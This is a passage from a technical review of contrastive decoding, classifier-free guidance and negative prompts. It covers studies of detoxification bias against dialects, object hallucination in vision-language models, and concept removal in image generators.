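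Even a helpful reference branch has unintended effects. O'Brien and Lewis found that their contrast lowered accuracy on the trivia questions from 72.2% to 69.9%. In a sample of 100 math problems, it reduced misunderstandings from 24 to 21 and missing steps from 22 to 20, but raised arithmetic errors from 4 to 8. The sample is too small to establish that the contrast makes arithmetic errors more common. In a separate test on bare arithmetic expressions, accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.4% to 57.6%.

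These experiments used models without instruction training. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) finds that instruction-trained models depend less on the decoding method, so the benefits and side effects may be smaller in current chatbots.

### Detoxification and dialect

Some of the earliest evidence of off-target effects comes from attempts to stop language models from producing insults and slurs. *DExperts* (2021), a forerunner of contrastive decoding, trains one small model on toxic text and another on nontoxic text, and adds the difference between their logits to a base model's logits. *GeDi* (2020) compares a small model's predictions under a desired label and an undesired one, and uses the ratio to adjust the main model's predictions. Features that are equally common under both labels should cancel, but a dialect that is more common under one label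 will not.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested GeDi alongside three methods that do not subtract a second set of predictions. One trains the model further on nontoxic text, another adjusts its activations with a toxicity classifier, and the third generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic. The researchers measured perplexity on nontoxic tweets in African American English and on equivalents in what they call White-Aligned English. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing among, so a higher value means it predicts the text less well.

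Before detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. The increase partly reflects a general breakdown, since GeDi's default strength made perplexity nearly infinite. But weaker interventions also had unequal effects. The classifier method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on nontoxic White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

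Human raters saw a similar pattern in the generated text. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they lowered quality more when the prompt was in African American English. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often with these prompts as with prompts in White-Aligned English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many genuinely toxic comments mention minorities in order to attack them. The dialect and mentions of minorities are therefore both more common in the training data labeled toxic. These are confounds, so a model steered away from the toxic data also becomes less likely to produce them.

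*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem also occurs without subtraction. The study tested filtering the training data, filtering the output, and the same classifier method, but no contrastive method. It measured the effects on dialects and topics mainly in models trained on filtered data. These models became worse at predicting all the texts, but their predictions worsened more for African American English than for White-Aligned English, and more for text about female actors than about male actors.

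Welbl and colleagues also warn that perplexity measurements can miss bias. An output filter that rejects every text about female actors may barely change the average prediction loss, even though the system then almost never produces such text. A small difference in perplexity therefore doesn't show that a detoxified model treats two groups alike.

Later research finds dialect bias in newer systems, but doesn't isolate contrastive decoding as a cause. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports bias against African American Language in reward models, which score replies during training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) audits models by their perplexity and their choice between continuations in the two dialects. It also uses activation steering to reduce the bias.

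*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), however, found that a Llama model stripped of its safeguards simplified its explanations even more in response to African American English than the original model did. Its readability scores were 11% higher, while its accuracy changed by only about 1%. Safety training may therefore reduce some differences between dialects, and GeDi's results with a 2019 model may not hold for current ones.

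## Does contrastive decoding remove hallucinated objects?

AI models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there, an error called object hallucination. Most of these models are language models further trained on images. *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (Huo, 2025) identifies the patterns they learned from text as one of the main causes. For example, a model may report a refrigerator in a kitchen photo because kitchens usually have one.

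Contrastive decoding appears to offer a remedy. A reference branch that sees the image poorly should rely mostly on language habits, so subtracting its predictions should cancel those habits and leave what the model sees. *YARD* (2026), which introduces one such method, describes the subtraction as suppressing tokens that depend more on prior expectations than on reliable visual evidence. Other methods weaken the reference branch in different ways:

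- Visual contrastive decoding adds random noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding keeps the image but adds a misleading instruction, such as telling the model that it is "a confused objects detector".
- Self-introspective decoding, which Huo helped develop, keeps only the parts of the image that receive the least attention (the weight the model gives each part when it predicts a token).
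- AvisC, short for Attentional Vision Calibration, does the reverse and keeps only the parts with unusually high attention.

All four use the score with a contrast strength, normally set to 1, and usually the plausibility cut-off.

Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks, POPE and CHAIR. POPE asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present and half about absent ones. It has three versions, in which the absent objects are random, common in general, or, in the adversarial version, likely to occur alongside objects in the photo. CHAIR compares the objects in a model's free descriptions with a list of those in the image, and reports how many descriptions contain a hallucinated object.

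### A shift toward "Yes"

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang traced POPE gains to a change in how often models answer "Yes". They tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On COCO photos, with absent objects chosen at random, the model answered "Yes" to only 39.2% of the questions, although "Yes" was right for half. Visual contrastive decoding raised this share to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about GQA photos, the model already answered "Yes" 54.0% of the time. The method raised this share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

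The shift toward "Yes" comes from the reference branch, which uses the noisy image. Given only the noisy COCO images, the model answered "Yes" to 28.2% of the questions, so the noise mostly made it miss objects rather than report absent ones. Suppose the logit of "Yes" is 0.5 below that of "No" with the clear image and 2 below with the noisy one. At a strength of 1, contrastive decoding adds the difference of 1.5 to the clear-image logit of "Yes", which ends up 1 above "No" whether or not the object is there.

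Yin, Si and Wang then built two sham methods with no reference branch. One adds a request to answer "Yes" if possible, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. On the COCO questions with random absent objects, they reached accuracies of 87.6% and 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for visual contrastive decoding and 87.9% for the self-introspective method. The second sham lowered accuracy to 76.4% on the adversarial GQA questions, where visual contrastive decoding also failed.

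These tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. Many papers instead report gains over random sampling, where the plausibility cut-off helps by itself. For example, when asked about a cell phone, LLaVA gave the correct "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Sampling would sometimes produce "Yes", but the cut-off removes it because it is less than a tenth as likely as "No".

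On GQA questions with random absent objects, the cut-off alone raised accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%. The full methods reached 85.2% (instruction), 84.9% (self-introspective) and 86.6% (visual). On the corresponding COCO questions, the cut-off alone added 1.8 points and the visual method added 4.2. The cut-off therefore doesn't account for the visual method's whole gain, but a shift toward "Yes" also helps on COCO.

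Small POPE gains are also hard to interpret because scores depend on which tokens are counted as "yes" and "no". In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) scored the same LLaVA answers with two rules. One compared the logits of two "yes" and "no" tokens that the model never produces in this setting, and the other included the tokens it does produce. On adversarial questions, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.1 under one rule and 82.2 under the other. This gap is larger than the adversarial gain in five of the six papers on reducing hallucinations that they surveyed. None of the six states its scoring rule, so it is unclear whether their gains are affected.

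### Whether the shift tracks hallucinations

A method could make "Yes" more likely overall and still favor correct "Yes" answers over hallucinated ones. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in the same LLaVA model. From 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photos, they selected the ones the model answered "Yes". About 3,450 of these answers were correct and 260 were hallucinations. For each answer, they measured how much the contrast changed the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit.

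If the contrast cancels language habits, it should reduce this lead more for hallucinations than for correct answers. The shift in the lead distinguished hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.523 for the visual method (indistinguishable from chance), 0.639 for the instruction method and 0.691 for the self-introspective method.

The average shifts show why even the higher values don't amount to a correction. The self-introspective method raised the lead of "Yes" by 3.11 for correct answers and 1.61 for hallucinations, strengthening most hallucinations. The visual method raised the lead by 3.60 and 3.32, and strengthened 96.5% of hallucinations. The instruction method lowered the lead for hallucinations by only 0.17, which rarely changes an answer because the median lead was 3.16.

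Whether a "Yes" answer was a hallucination explained less than 1% of the variation in the visual method's shift, and less than 3% for the other two methods. These percentages are low partly because only 7% of the "Yes" answers were hallucinations. If the shifts for hallucinated and correct answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.691 would correspond to about 3% here but about 11% if half the answers were hallucinations, so the self-introspective shift is more informative than the 3% suggests.

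An AUROC near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too insensitive to find a real effect. To check this, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial "oracle" shift, using a probe that estimates whether the object is present. The oracle lowers "Yes" most when that estimate is low. It reached an AUROC of about 0.89, so the test can detect a selective shift.

They then added a selective component to each method's real shift and increased it until the AUROC rose above its original confidence interval. A component of 0.15 was enough for the visual method, whose average shift was 3.64. For the other two methods, the smallest detectable components were 1/9 and 1/18 of the average shift. The visual method could still have a selective effect below 0.15, but an effect that small would almost never change an answer.

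The probe results suggest that the subtraction fails because the reference branches still contain information about whether the object is present. Probes on these branches reached AUROCs of 0.78 for the visual method, 0.80 for the self-introspective method and 0.94 for the instruction method. The subtraction therefore cancels some of the visual evidence it was meant to preserve. This explanation fits the instruction method best, because its reference branch receives the intact image.

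Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with the same number for every question. Adding 0.84 to the lead of "Yes" gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.9% for the best contrastive method. They picked the number that worked best on these questions, which gives it an advantage. But replacing the visual method's shifts with their average also raised accuracy, from 85.0% to 86.5%, and doing the same for the self-introspective method raised it from 85.9% to 86.4%.

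For free descriptions, they used 500 COCO photos and three models, including the newer Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. The table gives the percentage of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrast and cut-off | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective contrast and cut-off | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
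| Cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for all three models. Adding a contrast to the cut-off made the results worse in all but one case. Yin, Si and Wang had found a similar pattern with greedy decoding, where visual contrast raised LLaVA's percentage from 21.6 to 25.4.

Finally, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast in LLaVA with random numbers with the same average and spread, and kept the cut-off. The percentage was 51.4 with noise matched to the visual method and 51.5 with noise matched to the self-introspective method, both at least as good as the contrasts they replaced. The noise was weak, with a standard deviation of 0.38 logits in the visual case, so the cut-off probably produced most of the effect. The result is good evidence that the contrast adds little, but not that noise is useful.

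### Comparing present and absent objects directly

Chen and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about some of these methods with CONCOR, a test that measures the contrast before the cut-off can affect it. Each of its 2,000 main questions shows a photo and five objects, only one of which is present. Some of the absent objects often occur in similar scenes. The contrast helps if the present object has a larger logit gap than the absent ones have on average. The results for LLaVA-1.5 were:

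| Method | Questions where the contrast helps | Accuracy at strength 1 | Accuracy at strength 3 | Errors corrected / introduced at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% | – |
| Visual | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% | 62 / 100 |
| Instruction | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% | 135 / 8 |
| Self-introspective | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% | 288 / 81 |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 255 / 15 |

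A higher strength amplifies the contrast without changing its direction, so it helped the two methods whose direction was nearly always right and hurt the other two. AvisC also had the largest average advantage for present objects in three other models and in questions with several correct answers. The instruction method was less reliable, and on the 7-billion-parameter version of another model, InstructBLIP, it lowered accuracy on single-answer questions from 47.2% to 41.7%.

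The accuracy figures come from random sampling, so some or all of the gain may have nothing to do with language habits. Suppose a reference branch gives all five options the same logit. At a strength of 1, the contrast then doubles every difference between the options. Greedy decoding would give the same answers as before, but sampling would pick the leading option more often. The contrast would also seem to help on every question where the present object was already ahead of the average absent one. Comparing the results with greedy decoding would show how much of the gain comes from this sharpening.

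The same doubt applies to Chen and colleagues' POPE results, which also come from sampling. AvisC raised the share of present objects that LLaVA recognized from 74.4% to 76.0%, and lowered the share of absent objects it reported from 8.1% to 7.0%. The visual and self-introspective methods raised both shares, which again indicates a shift toward "Yes". A selective correction would produce AvisC's pattern, but so would less random answers. In Bendre and colleagues' greedy run on the same type of questions, LLaVA recognized 76.7% of present objects and reported 5.7% of absent ones, both better than AvisC's results. The two setups may differ in other details, but these results don't show an advantage for AvisC over greedy decoding.

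AvisC's advantage also disappeared in free descriptions. On the AMBER benchmark, 48.0% of its responses contained hallucinations, compared with 46.4% without a contrast. The self-introspective method lowered the figure to 39.0% and the instruction method to 40.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute AvisC's result partly to the text it produces before mentioning an object. When they had the ordinary model continue from openings written with AvisC, its hallucination rate rose from 21.3% to 23.3%. So a contrast can favor the right object at one step and still lead to more errors later.

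### Declining to answer

In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested visual contrastive decoding on photos and questions from blind people, including some questions that a model should decline because the image doesn't show the answer. The method reduced correct refusals in all five models for which they give detailed results. One LLaVA model went from declining 25.3% of the unanswerable questions to declining 6.0%, and Qwen3-VL went from 16.3% to 15.1%.

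This off-target effect comes from the choice of reference branch. A noisy image gives the model good reason to express uncertainty, which the subtraction then penalizes. Telling the model to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reference branch usually responds to that instruction more strongly than the main branch. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave the instruction out of both sides of the subtraction and apply it only to the main prediction. In a test of LLaVA on photos of food, this method kept twice as many warranted refusals as the ordinary contrast, with the same number of correct answers.

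The food test also gives some evidence for the visual method. Without the instruction, the method improved dish recognition in four of the five models, for example from 53.9% to 57.0% in Qwen3-VL. A shift toward "Yes" can't explain this, since the answers were names of dishes. On the blind users' questions, however, the method lowered the score for correct answers in all five models.

### Hallucinated sounds

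Researchers also apply contrastive decoding to models that answer questions about audio recordings. Khalooei and Sabokrou (2026), in *Does Location Matter?*, asked models whether a certain sound occurs in a clip and used the same question without audio as the reference branch. They scored only the questions that each model had originally answered "yes". For Qwen2-Audio, the contrast raised accuracy on these questions from 57.1% to 68.2%. It corrected 40.7% of the hallucinations but also reversed 11.1% of the correct "yes" answers.

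This gain looks like another change of threshold, this time toward "no". Without audio, Qwen2-Audio gave "yes" an average probability of 93.5% for sounds that were present and 92.8% for hallucinated ones, so the subtraction removed almost the same amount from both. If the reference probability is 93%, a contrast of strength 1 is equivalent to accepting "yes" only when its probability with the audio exceeds about 78%, rather than 50%. A stricter threshold helps a model that originally answered "yes" to 87% of the questions.

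The same contrast made no difference to a second model, Audio Flamingo 3, which answered "yes" to only 11% of the questions and was right 93.0% of the time when it did. Without audio, its probability of "yes" was close to zero, so the subtraction pushed its answers toward "yes". That can't change an answer that is already "yes", and the study scored only those. A different contrast, whose reference branch lacked the part of the recording most similar to the sound being asked about, corrected 4 hallucinations but reversed 45 correct claims, lowering accuracy by 3.4 points. On a third model, Qwen2.5-Omni, the three contrasts that Khalooei and Sabokrou tested raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

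### Where the studies disagree

Yin, Si and Wang conclude that contrastive decoding doesn't reduce hallucinations, and so do Bendre and colleagues. Chen and colleagues conclude that it depends on the method. All three studies tested the visual, instruction and self-introspective methods and used the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, so different models can't explain the disagreement. Only Chen and colleagues tested AvisC. The audio study used other models and other reference branches, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the results for images.

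The three image studies largely agree that the visual method doesn't separate hallucinated from correct "Yes" answers. In CONCOR, it favors absent objects slightly more often than present ones. It improves dish recognition, so it can help with some tasks, but this doesn't show that it removes hallucinated objects.

The disagreement matters most for the self-introspective method, and part of it comes from how success is defined. Bendre and colleagues look for a contrast that raises the logits of real objects and lowers those of hallucinated ones. But when two objects compete for the same position in a sentence, only the difference between their gaps determines which one the contrast favors. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, the method's average adjustment was higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones in all three models: 0.51 versus −0.19 in LLaVA, 0.57 versus 0.23 in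 Qwen2.5-VL, and 1.08 versus 0.43 in InternVL3. This agrees with CONCOR, but because the averages combine different steps and images, they don't show how often a real object overtook a hallucinated one.

A contrast can therefore carry some information about what is in an image without isolating language habits. That information may not be useful, since greedy decoding has so far produced fewer hallucinations in free descriptions than either the visual or the self-introspective method. Much of the evidence still comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. POPE may not resolve the question for newer models, because *To See or To Please* (2026) reports that seven of the nine models it tested already exceed 85% accuracy, which makes it hard to tell a real correction from a shift in the threshold.

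## Classifier-free guidance and negative prompts

Image generators apply a similar subtraction to predictions of noise. At each denoising step of the method that Ho and Salimans introduced, the program combines the network's predictions with the real prompt and with an empty one before it removes any noise:

guided prediction = empty-prompt prediction + γ × (prompt prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

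Here γ is the guidance scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the program uses the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect. If the network predicts 0.2 for one pixel with the empty prompt and 0.3 with the real one, a scale of 3 gives 0.5. O'Brien and Lewis use the same formula for contrastive decoding, with γ equal to 1 + β.

### The difference as an implicit classifier

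The formula imitates a classifier that estimates how likely a noisy image x is to match a condition c, such as a prompt. Bayes' rule expresses this probability as:

p(c given x) = p(x given c) × p(c) / p(x)

The next step is to take logarithms, then the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the image raises a quantity fastest. Since p(c) doesn't depend on the image, it drops out:

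gradient of log p(c given x) = gradient of log p(x given c) − gradient of log p(x)

A diffusion network's noise prediction is approximately the gradient of the noisy image's log-probability, multiplied by a negative number. The difference between its predictions with and without the prompt is therefore approximately the classifier's gradient, multiplied by the same negative number. Because of the negative sign, subtracting more of this difference from the image makes the prompt more probable.

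This interpretation is exact only when the predictions are perfect. Ho and Salimans point out that training does not guarantee that the difference between two learned predictions is the gradient of any classifier.

The same derivation works for a language model that predicts the next token with and without a prompt. For any token w:

log p(w given prompt and text) − log p(w given text) = log p(prompt given text and w) − log p(prompt given text)

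The last term is the same for every token, so the difference ranks tokens by how strongly they suggest the prompt. Suppose a prompt for a story about whales raises the probability of "ocean" from 1% to 8% and leaves "the" at 10%. At a scale of 2, "ocean" gets a weight of 0.01 × 8² = 0.64 and "the" gets 0.10, so "ocean" becomes more than six times as likely as "the". This is contrastive decoding with the prompt-free run as the reference branch.

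### Why guidance overshoots

At each noise level, the guided prediction matches a distribution proportional to p(x) × p(c given x)^γ. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that the finished images don't come from the noise-free version of this distribution. Ordinary denoising works because the distributions at all noise levels are noisy versions of the same data. Raising probabilities to a power breaks this relationship, because adding noise and then raising to a power gives a different result from doing the two in the opposite order.

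A case with one number per data point shows the size of the error. Suppose each data point is a condition plus random noise. The condition follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and so does the noise. The data as a whole then have mean 0 and variance 2, while data with a condition of 1 have mean 1 and variance 1. Bradley and Nakkiran solved this case for a condition of 0. With a condition of 1 and a guidance scale of 3, their equations give:

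| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Real data with a condition of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intended distribution | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Guided samples, with fresh random noise at each step | 1.75 | 0.39 |
| Guided samples, without fresh noise | 2 | 0.25 |

Even the intended distribution overshoots the real data, because the power favors points that fit the condition unusually well. The sampling procedure then overshoots the intended distribution. The gap grows with the scale. At a scale of 8, the intended variance is 0.22, but the version without fresh noise has a variance of only 0.008. The version with fresh noise has about half the intended variance at high scales. (The text of the paper says "about twice", but its formulas give half.)

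Guidance can also move samples when it should have no effect. In Bradley and Nakkiran's second case, the data form two well-separated clusters. The intended distribution for one cluster almost matches the cluster itself, because the classifier is already certain there. But the clusters merge at high noise levels, so guidance pushes samples away from the other cluster and they end up in the wrong place.

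Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* that this problem fades when the data have many dimensions, as images do. In their comparison of two clusters, guidance shifted the mean and reduced the variance in 2 dimensions but had practically no such effect in 200. In their analysis, a sample's cluster is determined early in the denoising. After that, the difference between the predictions with and without the condition is zero, so guidance has no further effect.

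This argument assumes exact predictions and classes that hardly overlap, but real networks make errors and many prompts describe overlapping sets of images. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues also acknowledge that guidance reduces variety in practice, which they attribute to the finite number of dimensions.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive an exact formula for guidance without fresh noise:

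actual probability ∝ intended probability × exp(−½ × γ × (γ − 1) × D)

D adds up the squared difference between the two gradients along the path to a sample, weighted by the noise rate at each step. Samples whose paths cross regions where the gradients differ strongly are therefore rarer than intended. The correction has no effect at a scale of 0 or 1, or if D is the same for every sample. In the example with one number per data point, the two gradients are equal at 2 when little noise remains, and differ more at points further from 2. This helps explain why the samples gather around 2 rather than 1.5.

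A language model avoids the problem for a single token, because the program can compute every token's probability and sample directly from the intended distribution. The problem remains for a whole text, because the program rescales the probabilities at every token rather than once for the complete text.

### Lost variety and oversaturated colors

The overshoot appears in real images as off-target effects. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) show in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* that a higher guidance scale makes images clearer but also pulls them toward a few standard compositions. In one example, an unusual picture of a palace becomes somewhat idealized. High scales can also oversaturate colors.

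Researchers often measure these effects with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Poor quality and missing variety both raise the FID, so lower is better. For a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, Karras and colleagues report an FID of 2.56 without guidance and 2.23 at the best guidance scale, 1.4. Limiting guidance to a middle range of noise levels lowered the FID to 1.68.

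Jiang and Ma's formula suggests that timing matters because the rate of noise varies about a hundredfold in a standard noise schedule, so a constant guidance scale gives far more weight to the early, noisy steps. Their schedule reduces the scale in those steps. In tests on three Stable Diffusion models, it reduced oversaturation at high guidance strengths and balanced variety and fidelity better.

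### Autoguidance

The two predictions differ in quality as well as in prompt, so subtracting one from the other captures both differences. Predicting noise with an empty prompt is harder because the image could belong to any category, and the network usually spends only a small part of its training on this task. The network that scored 2.56 with category labels has a counterpart without labels that scored a worse 11.67. The quality difference is a welcome confound, and Karras and colleagues argue that it explains why guidance makes images look better.

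"Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself" separates the effect of the label from the effect of network quality with a method called autoguidance. Both networks receive the same label, but the reference network is smaller and less trained. The guided prediction then moves away from the weaker network's errors without also exaggerating the label. On ImageNet, autoguidance lowered the FID from 2.56 to 1.34 with labels and from 11.67 to 3.86 without them.

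A weaker network helps only if it makes the same kinds of errors as the main network. To test this, Karras and colleagues damaged two copies of a good network, one more than the other. They used the less damaged copy as the main network and the other as the reference branch. The two kinds of damage were dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal values, and extra noise in the input image.

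| Damage to the main copy | Damage to the reference copy | FID of the main copy alone | Best FID with guidance | Best scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dropout | 10% dropout | 4.98 | 2.55 | 2.25 |
| 10% more noise | 20% more noise | 3.96 | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| Dropout | Noise | – | No improvement | 1 |
| Noise | Dropout | – | No improvement | 1 |

When the kinds of damage matched, guidance restored the FID of the undamaged network, 2.56. When they differed, no amount of guidance helped.

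This is a controlled test of when errors cancel, because the correct result is known and the researchers chose the errors. The arithmetic is the same as for contrastive decoding. If the reference copy has the main copy's error at twice the size, the error disappears at a guidance scale of 2, which is close to the best scales in the experiment. If the reference copy's error is unrelated, guidance at that scale doubles the main copy's error and adds a second one. The reference copy was also the more damaged one in the mismatched pairs, so using a worse copy as the reference is not enough to make the errors cancel.

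FID describes a whole collection of images, so this test can't show that guidance repaired each image. Dropout or extra noise also wouldn't make a good reference branch for an ordinary network, because its errors are of other kinds. When Karras and colleagues made reference branches by damaging an otherwise undamaged main network in these ways, guidance didn't work at all. Reference branches that were smaller or trained less did work, because every real network is to some extent too small and undertrained. FID was 1.51 with less training alone, 2.13 with a smaller size alone, and 1.34 with both.

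### What a negative prompt subtracts

Guidance can also be used to keep something out of an image. Asking for its absence in the ordinary prompt works poorly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion almost always draws a mustache when a prompt asks for a gentleman "without a mustache". *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that words such as "no" and "without" can make the unwanted object appear more often.

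A negative prompt names the unwanted content separately. In the version that Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*, describe, it replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so the program amplifies the difference between the wanted and unwanted prompts. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, describe another version, which subtracts a separate difference:

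guided prediction = prompt prediction − λ × (negative-prompt prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

The strength λ is usually constant, so the program subtracts the difference even when the unwanted content is absent. This subtraction divides the probability of an image x by p(unwanted content given x)^λ. Suppose two breakfast photos contain no egg, but the implicit classifier gives "egg" a probability of 1% for one and 0.01% for the other. With λ at 1, the negative prompt "egg" multiplies the second photo's probability relative to the first by 100, though both are equally acceptable. The division favors images that are as unlike an egg as possible, so it pushes samples away from ordinary images.

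*ContrastiveCFG* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with artificial data in three clusters. Two contain only blue points, and the third contains both blue and red. A negative prompt for red moved both all-blue clusters away from their original positions, though it should have left them alone.

Koulischer and colleagues found a similar effect in images of an English breakfast. The negative prompt "an egg" removed the egg. An unrelated negative prompt, "The view of a skyline", also changed parts of the picture, including a teacup, even though the picture had no skyline.

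The timing of a negative prompt also matters. Koulischer and colleagues cite an argument by Ban and colleagues (2024) that negative prompts are useful only after the ordinary prompt has started to produce the unwanted features. Golan and colleagues use a related idea to generate unfamiliar objects. At each step, they use a second model to recognize what is in the unfinished image, such as a "cat", and add it to the negative prompt.

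### Subtracting only when the content is present

Koulischer and colleagues replace the division with a multiplication by 1 − p(unwanted content given x). In the breakfast example, the two photos then get factors of 0.99 and 0.9999, which hardly differ. The gradient of this new factor points in the same direction as before, but has a variable weight:

weight = λ × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the estimated probability that the image contains the unwanted content. When λ is 1, the weight is 0.01 if p is 1%, 1 if p is 50%, and 9 if p is 90%. The program updates p at every step by checking whether the new image is closer to the negative-prompt prediction or to the general one. When Koulischer and colleagues removed one of ten classes of small images, this method had fewer side effects than a fixed negative prompt at the same high level of removal. They tested only five text prompts, and didn't use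 a classifier to check whether the unwanted object was gone.

The method can subtract too little when wanted and unwanted content overlap. In Chang, Lee and colleagues' artificial data, it left points in the mixed cluster because a point there is never clearly "red". Their alternative bases the weight on the distance between the negative-prompt and empty-prompt predictions. A large distance suggests that the unwanted content is absent, so the weight falls toward zero.

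They tested both methods on 100 pairs of similar ImageNet classes, such as malamutes and Siberian huskies, with one class wanted and the other unwanted, and generated 100 images per pair. They also tested Perp-Neg, an earlier method that leaves out the part of the negative difference parallel to the positive one. The last column shows the distance from real images, using a measure similar to FID.

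| Method | Images in the wanted class | Images outside the unwanted class | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed negative prompt | 49.6% | 99.96% | 457 |
| Weight by estimated probability | 83.1% | 98.86% | 215 |
| Perp-Neg | 85.4% | 99.58% | 215 |
| Weight by distance between predictions | 91.0% | 99.32% | 191 |

The fixed negative prompt avoided the unwanted class almost perfectly, but half of its images weren't in the wanted class either. The comparison doesn't include guidance without a negative prompt, so we can't tell whether even the best method reduces accuracy somewhat.

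Choi and colleagues instead subtract only when their estimate of how strongly the unwanted content is present exceeds a threshold. To make this estimate, they check whether the prompt's prediction is closer to the negative-prompt prediction than to the empty-prompt one, and combine this evidence over the steps so far with a forecast of the finished image. When the estimate exceeds the threshold, they calculate the smallest change that would bring it back to the threshold, and in practice apply a somewhat larger one.

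In their main test, they tried to prevent nudity in images generated from prompts designed to produce it. The table shows the share of prompts in one such set, P4D, that still produced nudity. The FID figures compare the protected and unprotected models' images for harmless captions, so a lower value means less unintended change.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4: attacks / FID | Stable Diffusion XL: attacks / FID | Stable Diffusion 3: attacks / FID |
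|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 85.4% / – | 74.8% / – | 67.5% / – |
| Fixed negative prompt | 33.8% / 51.7 | 20.5% / 44.8 | 13.9% / 35.8 |
| Weight by estimated probability | 22.5% / 56.0 | 14.6% / 50.3 | 13.2% / 34.1 |
| Threshold | 2.6% / 36.1 | 6.0% / 44.8 | 6.0% / 35.5 |

The threshold method removed more of the unwanted content than a fixed negative prompt did in all three models. Its advantage on harmless images was large only for the oldest model, so it may not prevent side effects any better in newer models.

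In a test of both removal and side effects, thirty people named the artist whose style they saw in each image, choosing from five options. Without intervention, they recognized Van Gogh's style in 83.7% of the relevant images. The threshold method reduced this to 25.9%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, while recognition of the other artists stayed at about 80%. The method that weights by estimated probability reduced recognition of Van Gogh to 30.4%, but also lowered recognition of the others to 72.4%.

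### Subtracting only what the prompts do not share

Even when the unwanted content is present, the difference being subtracted may contain something that the ordinary prompt needs. Ko and colleagues therefore remove the shared part before subtracting. They work on the output of attention, the part of the network that brings information from the text into the image. At each position in the image, attention produces one vector from the ordinary prompt and another from the negative prompt. They split the negative vector into parts parallel and perpendicular to the ordinary vector, and subtract only the perpendicular part.

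For example, let the ordinary vector be (2, 0) and the negative vector (1, 1). Subtracting the whole negative vector gives (1, −1), which halves the content that the user asked for. The part of the negative vector perpendicular to the ordinary vector is (0, 1), and subtracting only that part gives (2, −1), which keeps the requested content. Ko and colleagues found that when they didn't restrict the subtraction to the perpendicular part, images degraded badly before the unwanted objects disappeared.

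They tested the orthogonal method on 200 combinations of a prompt and an object that the image generator FLUX often adds without being asked, such as a bathtub in "A bathroom". In a study, 111 participants selected every image that lacked the unwanted object and still matched the prompt. The orthogonal method scored 70.8%. The next best approach, which generates an image and then edits the object out, scored 52.0%, and the conventional negative prompt scored 36.4%.

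The method was less effective for objects associated with a place or an event. In one failure, studio lights remained partly visible. The method's design may contribute to this, because it doesn't remove any component of the unwanted object's vector that is parallel to the ordinary prompt's vector.

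## Steering vectors: how they are built and what else they pick up

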